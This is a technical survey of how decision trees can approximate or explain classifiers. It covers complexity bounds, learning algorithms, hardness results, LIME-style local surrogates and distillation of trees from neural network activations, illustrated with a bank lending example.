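The main step is a 2002 theorem by Clifford Smyth. It implies that if all but a fraction ε³/30 of inputs have sufficient reasons with at most s features, then some tree with depth of order s²/ε³ has error at most ε. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε³/30 of inputs can have a shortest reason with more than 30C/ε³ features. Substituting 30C/ε³ for s gives the formula.

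An exact tree must classify every input correctly, including those with the longest reasons. By a classical inequality, its depth need not exceed c₁c₀, where c₁ and c₀ are the greatest lengths of a shortest reason in the two classes. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives an example where the longest of these reasons is much longer than the average. Applied to a bank, the example is a rule that approves applicants if they have a guarantor or pass all of 19 other checks. An applicant with no guarantor who passes every check has a shortest reason of 19 features, but the average length is about 1.5. A tree that tests only for a guarantor is wrong about one of the 1,048,576 possible kinds of applicant.

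This example and three classifiers with very large exact trees show how much the results of approximation can vary. The table assumes that all inputs are equally common.

| Classifier | Average shortest reason | Depth of an exact tree | Approximate tree | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, or all 19 other checks | 1.5 features | 20 | one test | 0.0001% |
| Any of 20 separate two-condition rules | 2.1 features | 40 | no tests, always "flag" | 0.3% |
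| Majority of 21 features | 11 features | 21 | depth 11 | 23.5% |
| Parity of 20 features | 20 features | 20 | depth 19 | 50% |

An exact tree for the 20 rules needs more than a million leaves, but a random payment matches none of the rules with probability (3/4)²⁰, or 0.3%, so a tree that always predicts a match is wrong only 0.3% of the time. Majority is much harder to approximate. Any tree of depth 11 has an error of at least 23.5%, and any tree of depth 17 has an error of at least 13.4%.

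The approximate trees for the guarantor and the 20 rules would be poor surrogates at many institutions. If most applicants have no guarantor and pass every check, the one-test tree is wrong about most of them. If most payments trigger no rule, a tree that flags every payment is wrong about most payments. Blanc and colleagues note that Smyth's theorem also holds for other distributions in which the features are independent, but features such as income and debt are rarely independent.

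The formula does not help in choosing an actual depth. With ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε⁹ is 10¹⁸, while a complete tree for the guarantor example has depth 20.

Turturean's main result gives a similar guarantee for scores. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 is a polynomial in yes/no features, and each of its terms multiplies at most D features. A feature's influence is the average squared change in the score when we flip it. Turturean proves that if the score has variance v, some feature has influence at least (v/D)⁷. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured a bound of this kind in their work on quantum computing. AI models produced the proof, and the Lean proof assistant checked it.

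Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain how this leads to a shallow tree. Test the most influential feature, fix its value, and repeat with the remaining polynomial until the score is nearly constant. Turturean's calculation implies that a depth of

(2D)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸)

is enough to come within ε of the score on all but a share δ of uniform inputs. Again, the number of features is absent, but the bound is enormous. With D = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 6.6 × 10²⁶. For classifiers that output only 0 or 1, earlier results had already limited the depth of an exact tree to a fixed power of D.

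### Close to one input

A surrogate may need to match the classifier only near the input being explained. LIME, a widely used method, generates altered versions of that input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple surrogate to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of the features, but it can also be a tree.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compare three kinds of surrogate, including a "neural decision tree" that replaces each yes/no test with a gradual transition. They give informal error rates for scores within a distance r of the input, where n is the number of features that matter locally:

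| Surrogate | Error in matching the score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | at least a constant times r² times the curvature of the score |
| Ordinary tree of depth d | at most of order 2^(−d/n) |
| Neural decision tree of depth d | at most of order 2^(−2d/n) |

A tree of depth d has up to 2ᵈ leaves, so the error of an ordinary tree falls at the general rate given in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. If ten features matter locally, halving the error takes ten more levels in an ordinary tree and five more in a neural decision tree.

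These rates, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call "indicative", are upper limits on error, so they do not establish which surrogate is best. The paper ranks ordinary trees as having the smallest error, but its rates for the two kinds of tree suggest the opposite order.

The rates for trees also leave out r, the size of the neighbourhood, which can change which surrogate is more accurate. Suppose the score is x² and we explain it near x = 1. Between 0.9 and 1.1 the curve is almost straight, and the best straight line has a root-mean-square error of 0.003, compared with about 0.014 for a tree with eight equal steps. Between 0 and 2, the line's error is 0.30 and the tree's is 0.17. A smaller neighbourhood makes both surrogates more accurate, but it helps the line more.

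Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained neural networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets. They measured the match by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average. Ordinary trees scored between 0.395 and 0.890, and beat weighted sums on six of the eight data sets. The tree scored 0.890 against the weighted sum's 0.297 on California house prices, but 0.506 against 0.865 on house prices in Ames, Iowa.

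Neural decision trees scored highest of the three on seven data sets. However, their gradual tests make them harder to read, because each prediction is the sum of contributions from every path in the tree.

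## Computing an approximate tree in polynomial time from the classifier's answers

A small tree may come close to a classifier without anyone having a practical way to find it. Suppose the classifier has n yes/no features and some tree with s leaves matches it exactly. We know neither the tree nor the classifier's inner workings, and can only collect the classifier's answers. The time it takes to find an approximate match depends on three conditions:

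- The answers may come from random examples, which are inputs drawn from some distribution and labelled by the classifier, or from queries on inputs that we choose.
- The method may work for any distribution of inputs, or only for uniform inputs, where all 2ⁿ inputs are equally common.
- The output may have to be a tree with at most s leaves, or it may be a larger tree.

A bank can query its own classifier as often as it likes, so queries are a realistic assumption for surrogates. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, also use queries to model converting a hard-to-interpret classifier into a readable one. Assuming uniform inputs is less realistic, because some kinds of applicant are much more common than others.

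Our running example is a lender whose classifier takes n = 100 features and has an exact tree with s = 64 leaves. We accept an error of ε = 1/16, or about 6%. Logarithms are base 2 unless written "ln", and O(log s) means "at most a constant times log s".

### Few examples, but a long search

A tree whose error exceeds ε agrees with the classifier on m independent random examples with probability less than e^(−εm). There are fewer than (8n)ˢ trees with s leaves, by the same count of shapes, tests and labels as before. The probability that any bad tree of this size matches the whole sample is therefore less than

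(8n)ˢ · e^(−εm).

For the lender, this falls below 1% at about 6,920 examples. Any tree with 64 leaves that matches that many examples is almost certainly an approximate match. The theorem on finite samples doesn't provide such a tree, because the tree it gives may have nearly as many leaves as there are examples.

So the lender needs few examples, but finding a matching tree with only 64 leaves is hard. Dynamic programming can find one by storing the best subtree for every way of fixing some of the features. There are 3ⁿ ways for n features, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 features. Koch and colleagues report that no known algorithm improves on exponential time, 2^O(n), if the output must have at most s leaves and the inputs may follow any distribution.

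### Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's recursion

In *Learning decision trees from random examples*, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989) found a much faster method by limiting a tree's rank instead of its number of leaves. A single leaf has rank 0. Any larger tree has the higher of the ranks of the two subtrees below its first test, or one more than their rank if the two are equal.

In the bank's six-leaf tree, both subtrees below the top test have rank 1, so the tree has rank 2. The 21-leaf tree for a bank that requires applicants to pass 20 checks has only rank 1, because every test has a leaf on one side. A tree of rank r must contain two separate subtrees of rank r − 1, so it has at least 2ʳ leaves. The lender's tree, with 64 leaves, therefore has rank at most 6.

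To find a tree of rank at most r that matches a sample, the algorithm works as follows:

1. If all the examples have the same label, return a leaf. If they don't and r is 0, report failure.
2. Pick a feature that takes both values in the sample, split the sample on it, and search each part for a matching tree of rank at most r − 1.
3. If both searches succeed, join the two trees under a test of that feature and return the result.
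4. If only one search succeeds, search the other part again, this time allowing rank r. Return the joined tree if this works, and report failure if it doesn't.
5. If both searches fail, go back to step 2 with another feature. Report failure when no features are left.

The algorithm saves time in step 4 because it never has to go back and try another feature. If the whole sample has a matching tree of rank r, so does every part of it, so a failure on one part proves that the whole sample has no such tree. If a matching tree of rank r exists, the search will get past step 5, because at least one subtree below that tree's top test has rank r − 1 or less.

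Let T(n, r) be the number of searches needed with n features and rank r. The algorithm makes at most 2n searches at the lower rank and one at the same rank, each with one feature fewer, so apart from the initial call

T(n, r) ≤ 2n · T(n − 1, r − 1) + T(n − 1, r).

Each extra unit of rank multiplies the number of searches by about n², so the limit is on the order of n²ʳ, which is polynomial in n for any fixed rank r. A tree with s leaves has rank at most log s, so the limit for such trees is n^O(log s). This is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows slowly with s. With 100 features, the limit is about 10,000 searches for rank 1 and 10²⁴ for rank 6.

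The method needs only random examples and works under any distribution, but it can output very large trees. A tree of rank 6 over 100 features can have up to 1.27 billion leaves. By the same counting argument as before, learning trees that large would take about 136 billion examples instead of 6,920. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler listed finding smaller trees as their first open problem. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had made progress on it for random examples since 1989.

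### Uniform inputs and influential features

When all inputs are equally common, the deep parts of a tree affect few inputs, since only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs follow any given path for k tests. Cutting off a tree with s leaves at depth log(s/ε) changes its answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For the lender, that depth is 10.

*Decision Tree Approximations of Boolean Functions* (Mehta and Raghavan, 2000) uses dynamic programming on trees of limited depth. The method needs only random examples, takes time n^O(log(s/ε)), and returns a tree no larger than the smallest exact one. But with the lender's 100 features, it may have to find the best subtree for each of about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ combinations of up to ten feature values.

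Blanc, Lange and colleagues shorten the search in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021) by considering only influential features at each node. A feature's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the class of a random input. Flipping a feature can change a tree's answer only if the input's path tests that feature. The influences of all the features therefore add up to at most the average path length, which is at most log s for uniform inputs, so at most (log s)/τ features can have an influence of τ or more.

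This helps only if some good tree tests an influential feature at every node. Blanc and colleagues prove that one exists by pruning the exact tree from the top. Wherever a test uses a feature with influence below τ among the inputs that reach it, they delete the test and keep whichever of its two subtrees agrees better with the classifier. Each deletion changes the answer for at most a fraction τ of the inputs that reach that test. The average path has at most log s tests, so the total error is at most τ log s, which equals ε when τ is set to ε/log s.

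The algorithm then searches for the best tree with at most s leaves, limited depth and only influential tests. It estimates influences by querying pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. Its running time, apart from logarithmic factors, is

n² · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

or about n² · s^O(log log s) when ε is fixed.

Queries are essential to this speed. Blanc and colleagues point out that a comparable method using only random examples would solve the well-known open problem of quickly learning a function that depends on only a few unknown features out of n. They make an exception for monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from no to yes can only move the class in one direction. For these, random examples are enough to estimate influence, because a feature's influence is proportional to its correlation with the class.

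| Method | Answers | Inputs | Leaves in the output | Running time | If no tree with s leaves matches exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | Random examples | Any distribution | Up to n^O(log s) | n^O(log s) | No guarantee |
| Mehta and Raghavan | Random examples | Uniform | At most s | n^O(log(s/ε)) | Error within ε of the best such tree |
| Blanc and colleagues | Queries | Uniform | At most s | About n² · s^O(log log s) for fixed ε | Error within ε of the best such tree |

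The last column matters for surrogates because a trained classifier will rarely have an exact tree with 64 leaves.

The query algorithm has a clear advantage only when there are many thousands of features and a small tree needs few of them. The lender has only 100 features, so the limit of 576 influential features excludes none. If we set the unknown constants in the exponents to 1, the algorithm's full formula gives about 7 × 10²³ for the lender at ε = 1/16. Ignoring ε gives a misleading comparison, with about 470 million for n² · s^(log log s) and 10¹² for n^(log s).

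*Open Problem* (2022) asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for uniform inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the algorithm that Blanc and colleagues published in 2021. The 2026 paper adds a query method that runs in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), tests the distribution of the inputs, and guarantees a good tree whenever the test passes. This protects a user who wrongly assumes uniform inputs, but the distribution of a bank's applicants would probably fail the test.

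### Random examples are not enough under every distribution

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's running time is probably close to the best possible for random examples. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, derives a lower bound from learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The task is to distinguish noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from random ones. If this takes exponential time in the number of unknowns, then no algorithm can learn trees with up to n leaves over n features from random examples in time

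n^o(log n/(log log n)²),

where the small o means that the exponent grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. The known algorithm takes n^O(log n), so little room for improvement remains.

Vardi's bound holds for an error of 10%, and even for error rates only slightly below that of guessing. It also holds if the output can be any model that is quick to evaluate, so the difficulty does not come from requiring a tree. The bound does not apply to algorithms that can query the classifier. Polynomial-time algorithms that use queries have been able to learn small trees since the 1990s, but they return logical formulas or polynomials instead of trees.

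### Why finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with queries

Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for some fixed ε above zero, finding an approximate tree with at most s leaves is NP-hard under arbitrary distributions, even with queries. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices containing at least one end of every edge. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, and so is finding one within a certain small percentage of the smallest size.

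They turn a graph into a classifier with one yes/no feature for each vertex. The classifier outputs 1 if exactly two features are yes and an edge joins their vertices, and 0 otherwise.

In any exact tree for this classifier, the vertices tested on the path of the all-no input must form a vertex cover. If the path tested neither end of some edge, the input with yeses only at those two ends would follow the same path and get the same label, even though its class is 1 and the all-no input's class is 0. So if every vertex cover of the graph is large, every exact tree has a long path.

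The tree also needs other tests, which can hide this difference. Take a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges. If it has a cover of 60 vertices, the classifier has a tree with at most

60 + 150 + 150 × 100 = 15,210 tests.

If every cover needs at least 66 vertices, the proof shows only that the tree needs at least 66 + 150 = 216 tests. The two ranges overlap, so we may not be able to tell from the size of the smallest tree which kind of graph we have.

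Koch and colleagues solve this by adding features to the classifier in a way that multiplies the first two terms but not the third. With a multiplier of 5,000, a graph with a cover of 60 has a tree with at most 1,065,000 tests, while a graph whose smallest cover is 66 requires a tree with at least 1,080,000. A fast way to find the smallest tree would then distinguish the two kinds of graph.

Queries don't help because the classifier is defined using only the graph's edges, so anyone can answer a query without knowing the smallest cover. Earlier proofs for random examples built the solution of a hard problem into the classifier, so a few well-chosen queries would have revealed it. In the new proof, the problem remains hard even if we give the algorithm the whole classifier, written out as a larger decision tree.

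### How much error the hardness results allow

The argument so far concerns exact trees. To cover approximate ones, Koch and colleagues identify a small set of inputs that forces any tree matching them to be large, then choose a distribution concentrated on such inputs. Their follow-up, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, gives a simpler bound. In the example above, if the graph needs a cover of 66, a tree with error ε has a size of at least

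5,000 × (66 + (1 − 4ε) × 150).

This exceeds 1,065,000 only when ε is below 0.5%. At higher errors, the bound no longer separates the two kinds of graph.

The 2024 paper also shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the output tree may be larger than the smallest tree by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100. The proof combines r separate copies of the classifier into a new one that outputs 1 if an odd number of the copies output 1. A tree can evaluate the copies one after another by attaching a tree for the next copy to every leaf, so the sizes multiply. The ratio between the two cases therefore grows from about 1.014 for one copy to about 1.014ʳ for r copies, which reaches 2 with 50 copies. The difficult part of the proof is showing that allowing the tree a few mistakes does not prevent this growth.

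The permitted error falls quickly as the number of copies increases. For 50 copies of the example, the paper's lower bound on tree size is positive only if ε is below about 10⁻³⁷. The theorem guarantees a fixed ε for each factor, but it can be far too small to matter in practice.

Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, these results rule out a general method that finds nearly smallest trees for every distribution and every ε in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. They don't rule out a fast method for surrogates that are allowed to be wrong 5% of the time. Koch and colleagues conjecture, but nobody has proved, that even with queries no algorithm can improve on Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's n^O(log s) under arbitrary distributions, whatever the size of the tree it returns.

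### Why greedy induction is fast but can fail

Practitioners mostly use greedy programs such as ID3, C4.5 and CART. These run in time polynomial in the number of features and examples, but may produce a tree far larger than necessary.

All three programs fail on the exclusive-or of two features out of 100. The class is 1 when the two relevant features differ, and the other 98 features are irrelevant. An exact tree needs only four leaves. But when inputs are uniform, half belong to class 1 both before any test and after a test of any single feature, so every first test has zero gain, including tests of the two relevant features. A test of one relevant feature has positive gain only after the program has tested the other.

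If the program breaks ties at random, it needs 30 levels of tests, or about a billion leaves, before half of all inputs follow a path that has tested a relevant feature. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) note in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that with n features, such a program may build on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before its tree does better than guessing.

On a finite sample, the measured gains differ from zero only by chance, so the choice of tests is essentially random. With 10,000 examples, the leaves hold about one example each after 13 levels. At that depth, only about a quarter of inputs follow a path that tests a relevant feature. The program can still match the whole sample, but for most new inputs its answer is no better than a random guess. Queries don't help if the program uses them only to estimate the gain more precisely, because the true gain is zero.

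Queries help if the program chooses tests by influence instead. Flipping either relevant feature always changes the class, and flipping any other feature never does, so the program finds the four-leaf tree immediately. For uniform inputs, the 2019 paper proves that splitting on the most influential feature produces an approximate tree with at most s^O(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε)) leaves.

But the influence method can fail too. The same paper constructs classifiers with exact trees of s leaves for which the method needs roughly s^(log s) leaves to get a good approximation, and may need exponentially many in s to match exactly. The paper also gives monotone classifiers for which ID3, C4.5 and CART all build trees larger than any fixed power of s. These are more worrying than exclusive-or because many real scoring rules are monotone, although the excess tree size grows more slowly than it does for exclusive-or.

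Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, extend the guarantee for influence splitting to any distribution in which the features are independent, even if some are much more often yes than others. If the best tree is complete, with all 64 leaves at depth six, their limit on the size of the greedy tree is

(e/ε)³⁶,

which is about 10⁵⁹ for ε = 1/16. A complete tree over all 100 features has only about 10³⁰ leaves, so the guarantee is no use to the lender.

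Greedy programs often do well despite this, and *On the boosting ability of top-down decision tree learning algorithms* (Kearns and Mansour, 1999) gives a condition that helps explain why. Suppose some single feature always predicts the class at least slightly better than guessing, even after the growing tree selects and reweights the inputs. Then the programs can combine these weak predictions into a tree with any desired accuracy. If each weak prediction has an error of at most 1/2 − γ, the limit on the tree's size depends on γ and ε but not on the number of features. Exclusive-or fails this condition at the top of the tree. A user who has not checked the condition can still run a greedy program and measure the tree's error, but a poor result would not show that no good small tree exists.

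### Explaining one decision from a tree nobody writes down

We can explain one applicant's refusal using only the path that the applicant follows through the tree. A complete tree with 40 levels of tests has about 1.1 trillion leaves, but each path has only 40 tests. Blanc and colleagues, in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use this to explain decisions using trees too large to write down. They define an "implicit" tree by a rule for choosing the test at any node, and apply the rule only at the nodes they visit.

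Their rule uses noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the class of a random input changes when we redraw each of its features with a small probability p. The rule tests the feature that most reduces the average noise sensitivity once we fix its value. In the exclusive-or example with p = 0.1, the noise sensitivity is 9.5%. Fixing either relevant feature lowers it to 5%, and fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged, so the rule finds the two relevant features.

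For a given input, the method works as follows:

1. Start with no feature values fixed.
2. Query the classifier on random inputs that share the values fixed so far, and estimate how much each remaining feature would reduce the noise sensitivity.
3. Fix the best feature at the value it has in the input being explained, and return to step 2 until the path reaches a preset depth.
4. Query more random inputs that share all the fixed values. If at least a share 1 − ε of them appear to get the same class as the original input, return these values as the explanation. Otherwise, return nothing.

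These explanations are weaker than sufficient reasons because they allow exceptions. For a bank applicant with a high income, no debt and no guarantor, the high income alone would count as an explanation at ε = 0.25, since the classifier approves three of the four kinds of high earner.

Blanc and colleagues prove that for uniform inputs, the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Let C be the average length of the shortest sufficient reason. The size of the explanation is at most polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the running time is polynomial in those quantities and n. They use the earlier result that short reasons imply a shallow approximate tree, then show that the noise rule produces a tree that is only polynomially deeper. If this tree is accurate enough overall, few inputs reach leaves where it is often wrong, so the check in step 4 usually succeeds.

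For comparison, Blanc and colleagues consider an earlier method that adds whichever feature most increases the share of matching inputs that get the same class. When the classifier computes the exclusive-or of two features, neither feature alone increases this share, so the method may add all the irrelevant features before the two that matter.

All the explanations come from one tree, so they don't contradict each other, just like the surrogate explainer's. For this to hold, the method must choose the same feature every time it visits the same node, even though it estimates the scores from random queries. We can also generate the first few levels of the tree to get a partial view of the whole classifier.

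If some tree with s leaves is close to the classifier, the method in *Reconstructing Decision Trees* (2020) can compute an implicit tree's answer for any input with poly(log s, 1/ε) · log n queries. The bound on the tree's size is s^O((log s)²/ε³), which is far too large to write down. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses implicit trees for monotone classifiers to find counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the original that receive the other class.

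The guarantee in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* covers only yes/no features and uniform inputs, which Blanc and colleagues call its main limitation. It also allows the method to fail on a share δ of inputs, which could include all of the bank's real applicants if they make up a tiny part of the feature space. Even when the method returns an explanation, the share 1 − ε is measured over random combinations of the remaining features, many of which may describe people who would never apply.

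## Computing a tree from a neural network's internal activations

The methods in the previous section use only the classifier's answers. But a bank that owns a neural network can also record its activations, the numbers that its units output for a given applicant. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proves that activations can make a small tree much easier to find. The proof assumes that the network computes the same function as such a tree and that its activations represent the tree's paths in a simple way.

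Aytekin's conversion also uses the network's internals, but it produces an oblique tree that can have exponentially many leaves. Boix-Adserà's method searches for a small axis-aligned tree.

### PAC-distillation

Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves similarly. Boix-Adserà defines PAC-distillation by analogy with PAC-learning, a standard theory of learning from examples in which PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". There is a source class F, such as a set of neural networks, and a target class G, such as trees with at most 64 leaves. The algorithm receives a model f from F and a sample of inputs from an unknown distribution, and returns a model g from G. It (ε, δ)-distills F into G if, for every f in F and every distribution,

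Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where error(g) is the probability that g and f disagree on a new input. So g is an approximate match, except with probability at most δ.

In PAC-learning, the algorithm receives f's labels for the sample but not f itself. Distillation is never harder than PAC-learning, because a distillation algorithm has f and can compute the labels, then learn from them. It can also query f on other inputs and examine f's weights and activations. The remaining difficulty is translating f into a different kind of model without knowing the distribution.

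Koch and colleagues' hardness result for arbitrary distributions holds even when the classifier's inner workings are visible, so Boix-Adserà needs a further assumption about the network.

### The linear representation property

Let φ(x) be the list of a network's h activations for the input x. A partial path of a tree starts at the top and stops at any node, leaf or not. We can treat a partial path P as a function of x that equals 1 if x meets every condition on the path and 0 otherwise.

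The network has the linear representation property for a tree, with bound τ, if every partial path P has a list of weights w such that

w · φ(x) = P(x) for every input x, and ‖w‖ ≤ τ.

Here w · φ(x) is the weighted sum of the activations, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit adds a lender's "high income" and "debt-free" features and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 if both features are true and 0 otherwise, so a weight of 1 on that unit is enough to detect the path "high income, debt-free". If the unit's output were a thousand times smaller, the weight would have to be 1,000. The bound τ excludes readings that depend on such tiny differences between activations.

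Boix-Adserà's theorem has these conditions:

- The inputs have n yes/no features, and there are two classes.
- The network gives the same class as some tree of size s and depth r on every input. Size here counts tests and leaves together.
- The network has the linear representation property for that tree, with bound τ.
- The length ‖φ(x)‖ is at most B for every input.
- Computing the network's output or activations for one input counts as one step.

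For uniform inputs, the algorithm then finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a tree of size at most s and error at most ε. It runs in time polynomial in n, h, s, τ, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ). No known method solves this problem in polynomial time using queries alone.

For arbitrary distributions, the running time is also polynomial in 2ʳ. This makes little difference for a complete tree, which already has 2ʳ leaves. But the 21-leaf tree for a bank with 20 checks has depth 20, so 2ʳ is about a million. For uniform inputs, the algorithm can avoid this problem by again cutting the tree off at depth log(s/ε). Boix-Adserà leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential dependence on depth for other distributions.

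### Extracting a tree of depth two

Suppose a lender's network takes 100 yes/no features and computes a tree with three tests. The tree first tests whether income is high. It approves high earners if they are debt-free, and low earners if they have a guarantor. The algorithm does not know this tree, but it can find it as follows:

1. Start with the empty path, which every input satisfies, and extend it by each possible answer to each test. This gives 200 paths with one condition.
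2. Probe each path by looking for weights, with ‖w‖ at most τ, that bring w · φ(x) close to P(x) on random inputs. Discard the path if the mean squared error is too large. The two paths in the hidden tree, "high income" and "low income", should pass. Suppose the four conditions about debts and guarantors also pass, and the other 194 fail.
3. Extend each surviving path by one more condition. This gives 1,176 distinct pairs of conditions, out of 19,800 possible pairs. For a deeper tree, the algorithm would now probe these pairs and extend the survivors again.
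4. For each path collected so far, estimate v(P), the probability that an input follows the path and the network approves it, minus the probability that an input follows the path and the network refuses it.
5. Use dynamic programming to assemble the best tree from the collected paths. If every leaf has its more common class as its label, the sum of |v(P)| over the leaves equals twice the fidelity minus 1, so the best tree is the one with the largest sum.

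If the inputs are uniformly distributed, each leaf of the hidden tree has |v(P)| = 0.25. These values sum to 1, so the tree's fidelity is 100%. A tree that tests debts and then guarantors has a sum of 0.5 and a fidelity of 75%.

ID3 would not find the hidden tree, because testing income first has zero gain, as in the exclusive-or example. It would start with debts or guarantors instead, and no depth-two tree that starts with either one has a fidelity above 75%.

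### Why few paths survive

The algorithm is fast only if most paths fail their probes. Boix-Adserà proves that most must fail, because a short list of weights can be used to compute only a limited number of different paths from the same activations.

Code each yes as 1 and each no as −1. The function for a path with k conditions, written as a polynomial, then contains the product of its k features with a coefficient of 2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ. Under uniform inputs, the products for different sets of features are uncorrelated. To read a path, the weights must therefore pick up a part of the activations that is uncorrelated with the part needed for any other set of k features. The total size of these parts is limited by B², and the weights can magnify each by at most τ. It follows that at most

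4ᵏτ²B²

different sets of k features can have readable paths. The total number of features does not appear in this bound. With τB = 10 and k = 5, it allows 102,400 sets, whereas 100 features have about 75 million sets of five.

The probes must be strict enough to detect the product, which contributes only 4⁻ᵏ to the mean square of the path's function. Boix-Adserà's lemma allows a squared error of 2^(−k−2), which is too loose, but its proof uses 4^(−k−2). The algorithm's running time remains polynomial in 2ʳ with this stricter value.

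### Trees recovered from trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the method on random trees over 100 yes/no features, with five trees at each depth from two to five. For each tree, he trained a five-layer residual network (one with shortcuts between layers) to reproduce the tree's labels on 100,000 random examples, or a million for depth five. He then ran the algorithm on the network to see whether it could recover the tree.

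At each level, the implementation kept a set number of paths with the lowest probe errors on held-out inputs, rather than using a fixed error tolerance.

| Depth | Paths kept per level | Agreement with the hidden tree | Average paths probed | Share of all possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all five | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 87% to 100% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
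| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 94% to 100% | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% for one, 100% for four | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The activations clearly contained useful information about the hidden trees, since the search examined a tiny share of the possible paths at depths four and five. But the search only required the true paths to have lower probe errors than most others, which is a weaker condition than the linear representation property. The paper compares the number of probes only with an exhaustive search, and a method that queries the network without reading its activations might have recovered the same trees.

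These networks were also favourable cases because each had learned from a tree with at most 32 leaves. A bank's network learns from real borrowers' repayment records, which may not follow any small tree.

### How many examples distillation needs

Distillation can need very few examples if we ignore computing time. Suppose that for every ε and δ above zero, some algorithm distills F into G. Boix-Adserà calls this perfect distillation and proves that, if the possible inputs can be listed one by one, about

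ln(1/δ)/ε

examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 examples, however complicated the source and target classes are.

The proof starts from the list of possible inputs. For any k, the target class must contain a model that agrees with f on the first k inputs. Otherwise no algorithm could get the error below 1/k when those inputs are equally common. The algorithm draws N examples, finds the one furthest down the list, and returns a model that agrees with f up to that point. This model can have an error above ε only if every example missed a tail of the list whose total probability is above ε. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most δ when N is ln(1/δ)/ε or more.

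If the feature space is finite, no examples are needed, because the target class must contain an exact match for f. That match may still be hard to find, and this result does not help find it.

*Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) proves a similar advantage for training one neural network from another. When k of n features are relevant, the original network needs at least on the order of n^(k−1) examples, while the network trained from it needs only 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n and k.

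A trained network rarely matches a small tree exactly, so a more realistic goal is a tree whose error is within ε of the best tree's. Boix-Adserà calls this agnostic distillation, and it can require far more examples. In the paper's construction, f always outputs 0, and the inputs come in pairs. Every model in the target class outputs 1 for exactly one input in each pair, so the best model chooses the rarer input every time. The algorithm can only learn which input is rarer from the sample. With 2m possible inputs, it may need at least

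m/(20,000ε²)

examples. For 20 yes/no features and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 262,000.

This problem is less severe for small trees, because there are far fewer of them than models in that construction. For trees with at most 64 leaves over 100 features, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 222,000 examples are enough to come within 1/16 of the best tree's fidelity with 99% probability. The bank does not need to know whether these applicants repaid their loans, because the network supplies the labels.

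### When no small tree is hidden in the network

The extraction theorem does not apply if the network does not compute a small tree. The algorithm still returns the best tree it can assemble from the paths it collected, and we can estimate that tree's fidelity on fresh inputs. The failure would be obvious if the network computes parity, because no small tree predicts parity much better than guessing on uniformly random inputs.

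For other networks, low fidelity would be harder to interpret. Perhaps no small tree matches the network well, or perhaps one does but the probes missed its paths. The theorem rules out the second possibility only when the network computes the tree exactly and has the linear representation property for it.

Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees are almost certainly inadequate for large language models, because these models memorise more information than a small tree can hold. He suggests other targets, such as a logical circuit combined with a large memory.

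### Whether trained networks have the property

The property has some theoretical support. Boix-Adserà cites proofs that after certain networks learn a function of k features by gradient-based training, their activations can represent any other function of the same k features. The size of the weights this requires depends on k but not on the total number of features. Before training, some of these functions would have required weights that grow as a power of the total number of features, with an exponent proportional to k. These proofs are encouraging for trees that test only a few different features, but a complete tree of depth five can test up to 31.

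Most of the other evidence concerns the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that networks represent meaningful features as directions in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples, including some language models that represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral.

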